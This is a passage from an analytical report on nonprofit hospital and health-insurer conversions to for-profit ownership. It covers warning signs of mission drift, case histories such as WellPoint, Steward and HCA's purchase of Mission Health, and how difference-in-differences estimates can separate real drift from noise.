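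The difference between hospitals and HMOs is probably due to who was buying. Hospital chains were outsiders who had to persuade a board to sell, while the managers of some HMOs were buying the organisations they ran. An HMO is also harder to value, because it owns few buildings and most of its value is in its members and its name. A low price is therefore most suspicious when insiders are buying and nobody else has had a proper chance to bid. Refusing the highest offer does not prove self-dealing, however. In two of the Carolina sales, according to local people, the community turned down the best financial offer in favour of a buyer that seemed more likely to stay.

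### Moving the business into a subsidiary

In 1992 Blue Cross of California announced that it would sell shares in a new for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks. It called the plan a "restructuring" rather than a conversion, because the nonprofit would continue to exist and would own most of the shares. It said that the conversion law applied only when a whole nonprofit became a for-profit business.

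The documents that WellPoint had to file with the federal securities regulator for the share sale showed that it would hold virtually all of Blue Cross's operations, including 2.1 million members and about $2 billion in annual revenue. The nonprofit would keep programmes for about 300,000 other members and a unit that processed Medicare claims for the government. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the WellPoint subsidiary was much larger than people had thought when Blue Cross announced the sale.

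A nonprofit's large voting share in a subsidiary does little to protect its mission if the subsidiary's managers cast the votes. Blue Cross would hold 80 million WellPoint shares with ten votes each, while the public could buy up to 17.25 million shares with one vote each, so the nonprofit would have 98% of the votes. But the people who ran WellPoint also exercised the nonprofit's votes. Leonard Schaeffer chaired both organisations and was WellPoint's chief executive. Of the other eight proposed WellPoint directors, five were senior Blue Cross executives and only three had no earlier ties to it.

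Executive gain was a prominent sign at Health Net but was harder to find at Blue Cross. The company had proposed share options for its managers but dropped them after talks with the Department of Corporations. Managers could still buy shares in the public offering like anyone else. A regulator who checked only whether executives were enriching themselves might have been reassured. The department approved the plan in December 1992 without requiring Blue Cross to endow a foundation.

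Over the next three and a half years, the sum intended for charity rose about thirtyfold.

| Date | Proposal | Value to charity |
|---|---|---|
| December 1992 | The department approves the restructuring | No endowment |
| 1993 | Blue Cross offers legislators $5 million a year for 20 years | $100 million in total |
| May 1994 | Blue Cross offers 22.5% of its stake in WellPoint | Roughly $470 million at the 1993 share value |
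| September 1994 | Blue Cross offers all of the nonprofit's assets | More than $2 billion |
| 1995 | Merger plan with Health Systems International, the renamed Health Net | $3.3 billion in cash and shares |
| May 1996 | WellPoint's shareholders approve the final plan | About $3 billion |

The first bargaining was with the legislature. *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*, a company history, reports that the California Medical Association put a fair settlement at $500 million. Gene Erbin, a lawyer for the legislature's judiciary committee, wanted a reasonable share of $2.6 billion, which he said was WellPoint's stock market value. Blue Cross's stake of about four-fifths would have been worth about $2.1 billion. Most of the eventual $3 billion was therefore visible in the share price in 1993, and only the rest can be attributed to later growth.

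Legislators settled for far less that summer. The dispute reopened because a new corporations commissioner, Gary Mendoza, asked Blue Cross in August 1993 how it would meet its charitable duties, and by May 1994 had decided its answers were inadequate. Governing's *Stinging the Blues* reports that he thought an offer of $100 million bore no relation to the value Blue Cross had built as a charity. According to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets*, the state concluded that the 1993 transaction had failed to protect the charitable assets.

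The September 1994 offer included all the money but kept the old directors in charge of it. They would have run the new foundation under a section of the tax code that allows political spending and has weaker rules on conflicts of interest. The approved plan split the money between two foundations and gave the larger one a majority of new, independent directors. The Los Angeles Times' *Health Giants' Deal Off* reported that when the merger collapsed in December 1995, Mendoza said the debt to the public remained. In February 1996 WellPoint proposed a recapitalisation that would fund the two charities without a merger partner.

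Throughout, Blue Cross said that the restructuring would not harm consumers and that a successful WellPoint could strengthen its charitable work. The second claim had some basis, since the shares did gain value. But the charity received that value only because a later official reopened a deal his department had already approved, which regulators cannot count on. By 1996 Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Missouri had tried the same restructuring with about 75% of its assets.

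### Preparing for a sale

In Maryland the signs appeared before there was a buyer. Schramm (2001) finished *Blue Cross Conversion*, a study of the insurer CareFirst for the Abell Foundation, a Baltimore charity, just before CareFirst announced in November 2001 that WellPoint would acquire it. CareFirst had already left the Medicaid and Medicare HMO programmes and was withdrawing from the HMO market for individuals and small groups. Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, had said that the company was raising its profits by, in effect, cancelling the cover of thousands of less healthy people.

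CareFirst had no obvious need to sell, since its reserves exceeded the regulators' recommended minimum by about 500%. The public was also still paying for its old mission. In 2000 the plan received a premium tax exemption worth about $13 million and a discount on hospital bills worth $31 million. The discount was meant to reward it for covering people whom other insurers avoided. Comparing that $44 million with what the plan still did for hard-to-insure customers would have been a simple annual test of drift that did not depend on a deal.

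Schramm argues that management was dropping risky customers to make the company more attractive to a buyer. This fits Hall and Conover's view of conversion as a gradual process, but an insurer that doesn't intend to sell may also drop unprofitable lines. CareFirst might have settled the question by explaining its strategy, but it declined to take part in the study, saying an inquiry could disrupt a possible merger. Companies in negotiations often keep quiet, so the refusal is only weak evidence of bad intent.

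CareFirst had also tried to become a publicly traded company and, when that failed, asked the legislature to let it become a mutual. Blues plans in Colorado, Maine and New Jersey tried to change state law before converting, usually to reduce or remove the duty to endow a foundation. Georgia passed such a law in 1995, and its Blues plan then argued successfully that it owed nothing to charity. Virginia's plan won a law that let it convert in return for $175 million for the state budget, without an independent valuation. Such a bill is among the earliest public signs, since it often comes before any application to convert.

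Larsen rejected the sale to WellPoint in March 2003, faulting the payments planned for CareFirst's executives and the way the company had looked for buyers. Health Net's critics had raised the same two problems twelve years earlier. Both distort a board's judgement in the same direction, because managers who will gain from a particular deal have little reason to find a better one for the charity.

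Managers can also gain from higher pay after a conversion, even if they receive nothing in the sale itself. Health Systems International, a for-profit company, paid its chief executive $8.8 million in 1994, while the chairman of Kaiser, a much larger organisation that stayed nonprofit, had a salary of $803,000. A ban on share options or bonuses in the deal therefore removes only part of the incentive, and a regulator would also need to see the new employment contracts.

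### Forecasts of harm

North Carolina's regulators tried to estimate the harm from a conversion in advance. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of North Carolina applied to convert around the start of 2002, and state law required it to show that the change would benefit the public. The state's consultants took the company's own target of a 4.3% rise in profits and worked out how much more customers would have to pay for the company to meet it. INDY Week reported that the consultants projected $562 million in extra premiums over five years and 13,791 more uninsured people on an average day in 2006.

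Martin Eakes, a campaigner who had helped win the state's strict conversion law, compared the $562 million with the $35 million a year that the new foundation was likely to give away. But the $562 million covers five years. Grants over that period would total $175 million, so the projected cost to customers was about three times the projected benefit.

The company called the figures purely hypothetical, and its chief executive dismissed advance estimates of the foundation's value as "puffery". The company has a point about the premiums, because the calculation assumed that higher profits would come from customers, and an insurer can also raise its profits by paying hospitals less or cutting its own costs. Earlier reports by the state's consultants had found no dramatic rise in premiums where other Blues plans had converted. But Dafny's later work suggests that such averages hide the increases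 in markets where the plan is large.

The forecast came too late to affect the decision. Regulators released it in July 2003, on the day the company withdrew its application after spending $18 million on the process. The company said the forecast had played no part. It said it withdrew because regulators were about to publish confidential business information and wanted to impose limits on premiums and oversight of executive pay that its competitors did not face.

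A more useful warning had been available for most of the 18 months since the application. A spokeswoman for the insurance department said that officials had repeatedly asked why the company needed capital and new technology, and had never received specific examples. The company said it had been forthcoming, though its officials admitted that large recent profits had weakened their case. Checking whether a company can give specific examples doesn't require a model, as forecasting premiums does, and a company with a real plan for the money should be able to give them easily.

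Regulators elsewhere also acted on expected harm. Kansas's insurance commissioner refused in 2002 to let Anthem buy the state's Blues plan, which was already a mutual rather than a charity, because she expected premiums to rise. Premera, the Blues plan in Washington and Alaska, filed a revised conversion application in February 2004, and coalitions of consumers, hospitals and doctors took part in the reviews, according to Community Catalyst. Washington's commissioner rejected the application that July, and higher premiums were again among his concerns.

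Nobody can check these forecasts directly, because none of the three plans completed its deal. On Dafny's evidence, a forecast that treats all customers alike is likely to overstate the harm in some places and understate it in others, so regulators would do better to estimate the harm separately for each local market.

The table gives the lead time for each sign, meaning how long before the sale, conversion or decision an outsider could have seen it.

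| Signal | Source document | Lead time | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak finances | Hospital accounts and Medicare cost reports | About two years | The 237 hospitals that Joynt, Orav and Jha studied |
| Low price with insiders buying | Conversion filing with the state | Under a year | Health Net, 1991–92 |
| Higher outside bids refused | Bidders' offers and press reports | About six months | Health Net, 1991–92 |
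| Most of the business moved to a subsidiary | Securities filing for the share sale | Weeks before the share sale, over three years before the full conversion | Blue Cross of California, 1992–96 |
| Withdrawal from costly customers | Notices to the insurance commissioner | Over a year before the decision on the sale | CareFirst, 2001–03 |
| Attempts to change conversion law | Bills in the state legislature | Often before any application | Colorado, Maine and New Jersey |
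| No specific reason for needing capital | Answers to regulators' questions | Up to 18 months | North Carolina, 2002–03 |
| Forecast rise in premiums | Consultants' report to regulators | None, since it came out on the day of withdrawal | North Carolina, 2003 |

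## Did regulators' conditions and the new foundations protect the mission?

Regulators worried about a sale can approve it with conditions instead of blocking it. In three large hospital sales since 2010, the buyers mostly kept specific promises about spending or bed numbers, while vaguer promises led to disputes. The promises also expired. Within a year after its main commitments ended, the new owner in Massachusetts agreed to sell its hospitals' land and buildings, and it went bankrupt eight years later. Foundations created from such sales have kept money in charitable hands, but they cannot require a hospital to staff its emergency department.

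### How a state reviews a sale

Rhode Island's *Hospital Conversions Act*, first passed in 1997, requires a hospital and its buyer to apply to the attorney general and the department of health, which have 30 days to say whether the application is complete. The applicants then have 30 working days to supply anything missing. If their answers are still inadequate, the agencies reject the application, though the parties may reapply.

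The attorney general has 30 working days after accepting an application to decide which documents will stay confidential. The two agencies publish a newspaper notice and write to anyone who has asked to hear about the case. They must hold a public meeting within 60 days of the notice. Each agency has 180 days from acceptance to approve the sale, with or without conditions, or refuse it. The deadline protects a hospital that is running out of money, but it also limits how long regulators can spend on a complicated deal.

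The attorney general must consider 37 criteria. Several would have caught the problems at Health Net, the California HMO whose managers tried to buy it cheaply. Those criteria cover whether the board invited other bids, whether anyone's pay depended on the deal closing, and whether directors or managers would get contracts with the new hospital or foundation.

The criteria for price include the valuation method, the multiple of earnings and the years from which the earnings come. These choices can nearly halve the price even when every figure used is accurate. Suppose a hospital earns $10 million in a normal year and $7 million in a bad one. A valuer who multiplies the normal year's earnings by eight gets $80 million, and one who multiplies the bad year's earnings by six gets $42 million.

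Even a careful valuation depends on forecasts. In the study of hospital sales in the Carolinas, buyers' returns tended to be fairly close to their cost of capital. Sloan cites a later study, Conover and Sloan (2001), that used more actual results and found that for-profit buyers' returns were on average well above the cost of capital, which suggests that many had paid too little. Both studies could adjust only crudely, at best, for the promises buyers made in addition to the price. If a buyer pays less because it has promised to keep services open, and then breaks that promise, the community gets neither the promised services nor the higher price.

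The Rhode Island General Assembly also wrote standard conditions for for-profit buyers. The director of health must either impose each one or explain in writing why not. The conditions include keeping the hospital open for a minimum period, reporting the profits paid to owners each year, and paying affiliated companies no more than fair market value. The buyer must report on its compliance by 1 March each year for five years, and it must pay for the state's monitoring. The agencies can impose penalties or go directly to court.

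Five years is short compared with how long an owner may keep a hospital. The Public's Radio reported that Rhode Island's regulators had approved, with conditions, the sale of two hospitals that were short of cash and that Prospect Medical Holdings had owned for more than ten years. The buyer was a nonprofit with no experience of running hospitals, and the attorney general required funding for a turnaround consultant.

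Pennsylvania's law, by contrast, was ambiguous about the attorney general's power over nonprofits' transactions. Sloan cites a case study that lists this ambiguity among the reasons nobody stopped the failure of the Allegheny system, a group of hospitals around a major teaching institution. The system's board, its auditors and the bond-rating agencies had not prevented it either.

### Caritas Christi and Steward

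Caritas Christi was a Catholic charity with six hospitals in eastern Massachusetts. Its buildings were old and its pension plans, which covered about 13,000 current and former employees, were badly underfunded. In March 2010 it agreed to sell to Steward Health Care, a company that the private-equity firm Cerberus had set up to buy it.

Massachusetts lets a charity sell to investors only if continuing as a charity is impossible or impracticable, so Caritas had to show more than that it might run better with their money. The attorney general, Martha Coakley, held a public hearing near each of the six hospitals and required every director and senior manager to answer written questions under oath. She concluded in the *Statement of the Attorney General as to the Caritas Christi Transaction* (2010) that without a sale at least one hospital would probably close and the pensions would remain at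 risk.

Steward paid the $495 million price by taking over pensions, debts and other liabilities. The sale therefore left no large endowment for a new foundation, and the public had to rely on Steward's promises. The table also includes Quincy Medical Center, which Steward bought from another nonprofit in 2011 on similar terms.

| Promise | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spend $400 million on the system | 4 years | $423 million spent or committed by November 2014 |
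| Keep the six hospitals open | 3 years, then 2 more unless a hospital kept losing money | Kept |
| Keep psychiatric beds | As above | Kept |
| Maintain community benefit spending | 3 years | Higher in 2012 than in 2009 |
| No share offering, sale of a hospital's assets or borrowing to pay dividends | 3 years | No breach reported |
| Keep a full hospital in Quincy | 10 years | Closed after 3 |

Steward told the state on 6 November 2014 that it would close Quincy by the end of the year, although the law required 90 days' notice. The hospital had lost $39 million on its operations in its last year. The attorney general's office waived the ten-year promise in January 2015, after the hospital had closed. In exchange, Steward agreed to run an emergency facility in the city until the end of 2016 and to keep clinics and charity care there until October 2018. This was probably the best deal available,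 since a court order to keep the hospital open would not have provided the money to pay its staff.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Reports on Steward Health Care System* (2015) describes an excellent record on Steward's promises, apart from Quincy, when the state finished monitoring it in December 2015. It also describes Steward's finances, which were much worse.

| | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
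|---|---|---|---|
| Operating margin | −1.1% | −2.6% | −3.5% |
| Cash, in days of spending | 10 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| Long-term debt | $326 million | $408 million | $413 million |
| Equity | $21 million | $64 million | −$185 million |

Changes in pension assumptions explain much of the swing in equity, but not the fall in cash. Steward's losses had been public for years by then. Commins (2013), in *Steward Health Lost $14.6M in 2011*, reported that the state's first monitoring report found that Steward was meeting its conditions while running a total deficit of $56.9 million.

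The individual hospitals looked healthier than the company. Their combined result improved from a loss of $18.4 million in 2013 to a profit of $14.4 million in 2014, but Steward had moved about $31 million of depreciation from the hospitals to the parent company. Without that shift, the hospitals would have lost nearly $17 million, only slightly less than the year before.

One of the conditions may have added to the strain. *Steward Health* (Kane, 2024) reports that Steward borrowed to pay for the $400 million of improvements it had promised, and that its debt reached roughly $456 million by the end of 2015. The old buildings needed the work, but the promise set an amount to spend without restricting where the money came from, so Steward could keep it and still become more fragile.

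In September 2016, less than eleven months after the fifth anniversary of the purchase, Steward announced that it would sell its hospital property to Medical Properties Trust, a company that owns hospital buildings, for $1.2 billion and rent it back. Steward Health Care's *Steward Receives $1.25 Billion Investment from Medical Properties Trust* (2016) presented the deal as a way to expand nationally and return Cerberus's original investment. Cerberus had put in $246 million, and Kane reports that it received a dividend of $484 million.

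Steward's Massachusetts business paid $107 million in rent in 2017, its first full year as a tenant, compared with $42 million in debt payments in 2015. The extra $65 million a year was a heavy burden for a company that had lost $75 million on its operations in 2014. Steward announced an operating profit of $131 million for 2015, but Kane reports that it booked a $132 million gain that year from transferring its pension plan. That gain would account for the whole profit if Steward counted it as operating income.

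Coakley's conflict-of-interest check could not have caught what came later. Ralph de la Torre, the chief executive of Caritas, became Steward's chairman and chief executive. Coakley found no improper conflict because the Caritas board had wanted continuity and nobody had yet negotiated the managers' pay. In 2013 Steward lent $30.9 million to some of its executives, who could repay by returning shares it had awarded them. Cerberus sold its stake in 2020 to a group of doctors led by de la Torre. In early 2021 Steward paid its owners a dividend of more than $100 million, when its net worth was already negative $1.5 billion. OCCRP's *How Private Equity and an Ambitious Landlord Put Steward Health Care on Life Support* estimates that Cerberus and de la Torre took more than $1.3 billion out of the company in total.

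Steward filed for bankruptcy on 6 May 2024. It closed two of its eight remaining Massachusetts hospitals that August, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Steward Health Care transitions*. One was Carney, which had belonged to Caritas. In September the governor seized a third, St. Elizabeth's, to keep it open. In response, the state passed a law that increased oversight and penalties and put some limits on private equity, which the governor signed in January 2025, as the Worcester Business Journal reported.

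Coakley was not necessarily wrong to approve the sale. At least one of the six Caritas hospitals would probably have closed without it, but all six were still open five years later. The pensions also gained federal insurance. The weaker part of the deal was that its conditions were short-lived. The ban on selling a hospital's assets lasted only three years, which is less time than a private-equity fund usually expects to hold an investment.

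### Mission Health and HCA

HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital company in America, bought Mission Health, the dominant hospital system in western North Carolina, for $1.5 billion in 2019. State law gave the attorney general, Josh Stein, only a limited review. He found that HCA had paid a fair market price, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Sues HCA* (2023). He also negotiated with HCA, which agreed to keep Mission's facilities open and maintain important services until 2029 instead of 2024, and to accept an independent monitor. Dogwood Health Trust, the foundation that received the proceeds, hires the monitor.

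For several years the monitoring gave no warning of problems. In November 2023 HCA wrote to regulators that the monitor had confirmed its compliance every year since the purchase, according to *North Carolina Attorney General Files Suit Against HCA* (The Source on Healthcare Price and Competition). Cancer patients had already protested against the closure of Mission's cancer pharmacy, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Timeline of Attorney General Josh Stein's Oversight of HCA Healthcare* (2023). Attorney General Josh Stein sued in December 2023, alleging that HCA had broken its promises on emergency and cancer care. His complaint (North Carolina Attorney General, 2023) attributed Mission's old reputation to the support and resources it had given doctors and nurses.

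Dogwood hired a new monitor, Affiliated Monitors, in April 2024, and Affiliated has found potential non-compliance three years in a row. The hospital may have got worse, but the new monitor was probably also stricter, because Stein's suit concerned cuts that HCA had made while the first monitor was reporting compliance. Reported compliance therefore depends partly on the monitor, and a change of monitor can look like a change at the hospital.

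HCA fixed some problems after the monitor raised them. It changed its charity care policy to rule out liens, which are legal claims on a patient's property, and federal regulators lifted a finding of "immediate jeopardy" in June 2024, according to Carolina Public Press. Immediate jeopardy is a warning that a hospital could lose its Medicare and Medicaid money because of threats to patients' safety. Federal regulators then issued another warning in October 2025 and Mission's fourth in January 2026, Clifford (2026) reports in the Asheville Watchdog. Charity care remained in compliance throughout 2025, so a regulator who looked only at that would have thought things were improving.

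The dispute over emergency care is about the meaning of HCA's promise to provide trauma services "generally consistent" with those of a Level II centre, the second-highest grade. On 27 July 2026 Judge Julianna Theall Earp sent most of the state's claims to trial. According to McDowell News' *Judge clears path to trial against HCA*, she found that by 2023 the hospital seemed to have had difficulty always providing care at that level, given its ratio of patients to nurses. But the contract did not say "always", and she could not tell what the parties had meant by "generally consistent". The only claim she dismissed, for lack of evidence, was that HCA had to offer ear, nose and throat surgery around the clock.

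Affiliated has struggled to get the records it needs. During Affiliated's 2025 review, Mission said that some records were privileged or proprietary, which Affiliated accepts as the hospital's right, and simply declined to produce others. HCA says that it supplied everything Affiliated asked for. Julie Mayfield, a state senator who campaigns against HCA's management, pointed to steep drops, described in the latest report, in the use of some services that Affiliated suspects HCA has in effect discontinued. A hospital can end a service without announcing it by leaving posts empty until patients go elsewhere. Patient counts would show this even if the hospital's list of services stayed the same.

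The attorney general can enforce HCA's promises only by suing. Earp ruled more than two and a half years after the suit was filed, and the court has not set a trial date. That delay is already about a quarter of the ten years that the promises cover. In 2023, according to the Asheville Watchdog, HCA's lawyers objected to a demand for information because it concerned compliance with a contract, although HCA had agreed at the time of the sale that the attorney general could enforce the terms. North Carolina Health News' *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state's authority to enforce purchase agreement* (2026) reported that in October 2026 HCA disputed the state's power to enforce the agreement at all.

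### Detroit Medical Center

Regulators' conditions held best in Detroit. Michigan's attorney general, Mike Cox, approved the sale of the nonprofit Detroit Medical Center (DMC) to Vanguard Health Systems in November 2010. He had concluded that the eight-hospital system would have to close facilities or end services without the sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Michigan Attorney General Approves Detroit Medical Center Sale*. DMC was the city's largest employer, and the Michigan Attorney General's *Report on the Proposed Sale of the Detroit Medical Center Hospital Businesses* (2010) described how heavily poor patients relied on it.

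Vanguard promised to invest $850 million, and Cox required it to keep the charity care policies for ten years. WKAR's *Michigan attorney general OKs DMC-Vanguard deal* (2010) reported that he also kept part of the old nonprofit, under the name Legacy DMC, to check on the new owner. The agreement contained 20 covenants. The owner had to report on 15 of them every year, and Legacy DMC had to monitor seven.

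The promises remained binding after a second sale. Tenet Healthcare bought Vanguard in 2013 and acknowledged that it had taken on the obligations, as Legacy DMC (2019) confirmed to the state. The investment came late but in full. Detroit Medical Center announced that it had passed the $850 million mark in 2017 and would spend another $2.3 million on two of its hospitals as interest on the delay. The interest was small next to the pledge, but the overseers could collect it without proving in court that the delay had harmed anyone.

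Detroit's overseers also reported failures. They warned of a "perceived deterioration" in patient care, according to Bridge Michigan. They repeatedly asked DMC to show that it was supporting research as promised, and said that it had made no credible case. In their final report, after the agreement ended in December 2020, they were broadly positive but gave part of the credit to the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that extended insurance to millions of people. They doubted whether DMC would remain a safety net without the agreement. The conditions in Detroit may have worked partly because the law made poor patients less costly to treat. Massachusetts had expanded coverage before Steward arrived, so Steward had no similar gain.

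### Exact promises and loose ones

The clearest comparison between specific and general promises comes from Steward's 2011 purchase of Morton Hospital in Taunton, Massachusetts. Steward promised to provide "at least substantially the same scope of services" for ten years, including at least 14 psychiatric beds for older patients. The specific number protected the psychiatric beds, which Steward kept, but the general wording allowed it to close the children's ward and the home care service later. The state judged that Steward had complied.

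Other commitments also differed in how specific they were. The Detroit commitments gave an exact sum for investment but were not exact about support for research. At Mission, trauma care depended on what the phrase "generally consistent" meant. The three teaching hospitals whose education programmes were not harmed by a sale had specific commitments in their contracts.

Precision has limits, though. An owner can meet an exact promise in a way that defeats its purpose, by keeping the beds but cutting the nurses. It can also be generous in what it counts toward a target. Steward included a $38 million "payment to make creditors whole" in its capital spending at Quincy, though it would have met the target without it. Keeping an exact promise also depends on the owner staying solvent. Steward's commitment to Quincy was as precise as the one to Morton, down to a 22-bed psychiatric unit, but Steward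 broke it in the fourth year.

Monitors also need money. Steward paid $1.5 million for five years of monitoring, or $300,000 a year, to oversee a company with annual revenue of about $1.8 billion. The attorney general's staff still spotted the falling cash and the shifted expenses, but the conditions set no limits on these figures. A minimum level of cash, or a ban on dividends while equity was negative, would have given staff a reason to act before the property sale. Steward's lenders had limited its debt relative to its cash flow, so such terms were not unusual.

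### What the foundations can replace

The count of about 100 conversion foundations with nearly $13 billion in assets dates from 1999, so it is too old to use as a current figure. Dogwood alone would add more than a tenth to those assets.

A large foundation can match, in dollar terms, much of what a nonprofit hospital system gave away. If Dogwood spends 5% of its $1.5 billion each year, roughly the minimum that federal tax law sets for private foundations, it will give away about $75 million a year. Caritas estimated that its six hospitals provided $37 million a year in charity care and $26 million in community benefits. But a sale that leaves no proceeds, like that of Caritas, creates no such foundation.

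Dogwood's purpose, to improve access to health care in western North Carolina, is close to what Mission did, but its work differs in kind. It cannot use grants to restore the emergency department without subsidising HCA's shareholders, and anyone who needs a trauma surgeon at night still depends on HCA. Foundations are better suited to work that can be done outside the hospital, such as clinics or addiction treatment.

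A foundation can, however, be a useful watchdog if it does not depend on the buyer. Rhode Island's regulators must consider whether a new foundation's board will be independent of the hospital, how the foundation will choose its directors and whether their terms are long enough. In North Carolina, Stein required Dogwood's board to reflect the region's population better. In Detroit, Legacy DMC included with its reports to the state a letter confirming that it had met its conflict-of-interest duties. Dogwood and Legacy DMC both later criticised the hospitals' owners in public. In the Blue Cross of California dispute, by contrast, the company's 1994 offer would have left its old directors in charge of the new foundation.

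Shares in the buyer create a different kind of dependence. The foundation created by the Health Net deal received 80% of the company's shares as well as cash. Suppose a foundation has $300 million in cash and $600 million in an insurer's shares, and gives away 5% a year, or $45 million. If regulators cap the insurer's premiums and its share price falls by 10%, the foundation loses $60 million, more than a year's grants. Its directors would have good reason to oppose the cap, even if it helped the patients the foundation exists to serve.

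Taking shares can make sense, because a charity paid in cash gains nothing if the business turns out to be worth far more. Rhode Island's criteria address the opposite risk, that the board has staked too much on the new hospital's success. A foundation can reduce both risks by taking shares and selling them over several years. HCA bought Mission outright, so Dogwood's income does not rise when HCA spends less on nurses.

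### Signs in the compliance record

Missing information was common in all three cases, including Detroit, where the conditions mostly held, so it is a weaker warning sign than it seems. Steward's audited accounts for 2014 were due at a state agency in April 2015 and had not arrived by the end of December, though the attorney general's office had obtained the figures. Kane notes that Steward had not published audited accounts since 2020. Mission withheld records from its monitor. In Detroit, Vanguard marked six attachments to its 2011 report as confidential, and they never reached the attorney general.

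The type of document helps to separate these cases. A hospital may have a good legal reason to withhold a contract or a patient complaint, but a company whose lenders require audited accounts can easily send a copy. Missing accounts therefore deserve more suspicion than a withheld memo. Steward's accounts were late nine years before it went bankrupt.

An owner's reports on itself are much less informative. HCA told the state in 2024 that Mission met or exceeded all its commitments, soon after federal regulators had issued an immediate jeopardy finding against the hospital. The Asheville Watchdog had to file a public records request to get that report, according to Mountain Xpress' *HCA hands itself a clean bill of health for Mission sale agreement*. In Detroit the owner and the overseers usually submitted their reports together. When the overseers raised concerns without the owner, outsiders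 could see that the two no longer agreed.

A request to change a condition is easier to interpret because it has a date and a stated reason. Steward made its request three years into a ten-year promise, with less notice than the law required. Hospitals can lose patients for reasons beyond their control, so the request alone doesn't prove bad faith. Quincy's losses were real, but they were also a sign of trouble across the company, which had only enough cash for two days of spending by the end of that year. HCA's claim that the state cannot enforce its agreement is a stronger sign of intentions, because HCA is contesting the obligation itself rather than asking for relief from part of it.

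The end date of a commitment is the only warning sign regulators have from the first day. The property sale in Massachusetts came soon after the five-year commitments ended, though that case is evidence of money leaving the hospitals more than of services closing. The best evidence on services is the fall in charity care when hospitals' Hill-Burton obligations expired. A monitor who stops work when the commitments end will miss the period when these changes happen. Mission's main commitments end in 2029, and HCA will have to decide before then what to invest there for the 2030s. The state could ask to see those budgets now, though judging by the record so far, HCA might well refuse.

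## How can a warning sign be told from noise?

Even if North Carolina obtained HCA's budgets for the 2030s, officials would still have to work out why a cut was planned. Hospitals spend less when patients move away or insurers pay less, as well as when an owner loses interest in the mission. A warning sign is useful only if it appears more often at organisations that are drifting than at others, and early enough for someone to act on it.

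### What makes a good indicator

Central bankers have a similar problem with financial crises. Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, in *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, examined how well measures of debt had predicted crises in up to 42 economies. Besides predictive power, they look for signals that come early enough for a policy to take effect, persist as the crisis approaches, and are easy to interpret, because officials tend to ignore signals that are not. House prices do badly on persistence because they often rise for years and then slow shortly before the crash, when an official cannot tell whether the slowdown is a bad sign or a welcome correction.

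Detecting mission drift takes some further tests, because the organisation under suspicion usually produces the data. One is to compare later figures with a baseline set before the deal. Suppose a hospital's charity care was 3.0%, 3.4%, 4.6% and 4.0% of expenses in the four years before a sale, and 3.5% in the year after. The buyer can call that a rise from the first two years, and a critic can call it a fall from the last two, unless the contract specifies which years count.

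An indicator also needs a comparison group, since a fall at one hospital means little if the figure fell at every hospital. It must give enough warning for the intended response, since an inquiry takes months and a lawsuit can take years. At least some of the data should come from a source the organisation does not control. Nobody should be able to improve the figure by moving an item from one heading to another.

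The indicators from the health cases each fail at least one of these tests.

| Indicator | Lead time | Who holds the data | How relabelling could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity care | Poor, since the first figures come after a year | The hospital, though an auditor can sample its bills | By moving bills between charity care and bad debt |
| Wage bill | Good, since payroll is monthly | The hospital | By moving staff to an outside contractor |
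| Competitors' medical loss ratios | Poor, since customers must first change insurer | Rival insurers and their regulators | The converted plan can do little |
| Higher outside bids | Good, but only before the sale | The bidders | The board can do little once bidders go public |

### Comparing one change with another

Economists usually build the comparison group into their estimates with a method called difference-in-differences, which Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call arguably the most popular design for studying effects without a controlled experiment. It subtracts the change at the comparison organisations from the change at the converted ones:

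effect = (converted after − converted before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose charity care falls from 4.0% to 3.1% of expenses at a converted hospital, and from 4.2% to 3.9% at similar hospitals that did not convert. The estimated effect of the conversion is (3.1 − 4.0) − (3.9 − 4.2) = −0.9 + 0.3 = −0.6 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison of the converted hospital alone would attribute the whole 0.9-point fall to the conversion. Comparing the two groups only afterwards would give a gap of 0.8 points, but 0.2 of that existed before the conversion.

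The calculation is easy, but it depends on assumptions. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) sets these out. The main one is parallel trends, which here means that without the conversion, the converted hospital's charity care would also have fallen by 0.3 points, to 3.7%. The two groups may start at different levels, as they do here, but they must have been changing in the same direction and at the same rate.

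The method also assumes that nothing changed in anticipation of the deal. If the hospital had already cut charity care from 4.4% to 4.0% to please a buyer, while the comparison hospitals stayed at 4.2%, the true effect would be −1.0 points. This is a real risk, because Blue Cross plans changed their practices before their conversions were final.

Spillovers can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose the converted hospital's uninsured patients go to the comparison hospitals, and without them charity care there would have fallen to 3.7%. The true effect is then −0.4 points, and the method overstates it by half. A researcher can reduce this problem by choosing comparison hospitals too far away to receive the same patients.

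Researchers commonly check for parallel trends by looking at the years before the change. Picone and colleagues estimated separate effects for the periods one to two and three to four years before conversion, to avoid blaming the new owner for an older decline. Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often miss real differences in trends. They describe a more cautious approach, which assumes that the trends diverged after the change by no more than they ever had before it. If the gap between the invented hospital and its comparison group had shifted by as much as 0.4 points in earlier years, the effect would lie between −1.0 and −0.2. If it had shifted by 0.7, the data could not establish that the sale reduced charity care.

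Wider insurance coverage can also look like drift, because it can reduce uncompensated care by as much as in the invented example. Dranove, Garthwaite and Ody estimate in *Uncompensated Care Decreased at Hospitals in Medicaid Expansion States* that uncompensated care fell from 4.1% to 3.1% of operating costs in states that expanded Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act.

Comparing a converted hospital with others in the same state removes most of this effect, but not all. The Commonwealth Fund's *The Impact of the ACA's Medicaid Expansion on Hospitals' Uncompensated Care Burden* reports that uncompensated care costs fell by about 2.5 points between 2013 and 2015 at the hospitals with the heaviest burdens and by 1.2 points at those with the lightest. If a converted hospital came from the heavy group and its comparison hospitals from the light one, the comparison would show an effect of −1.3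 points even without drift. The comparison group should therefore match the converted hospital's starting level. Calculating the change as a proportion also helps, since costs fell by about 40% both at the most burdened hospitals and across the expansion states as a whole.

### When the comparison group drifts too

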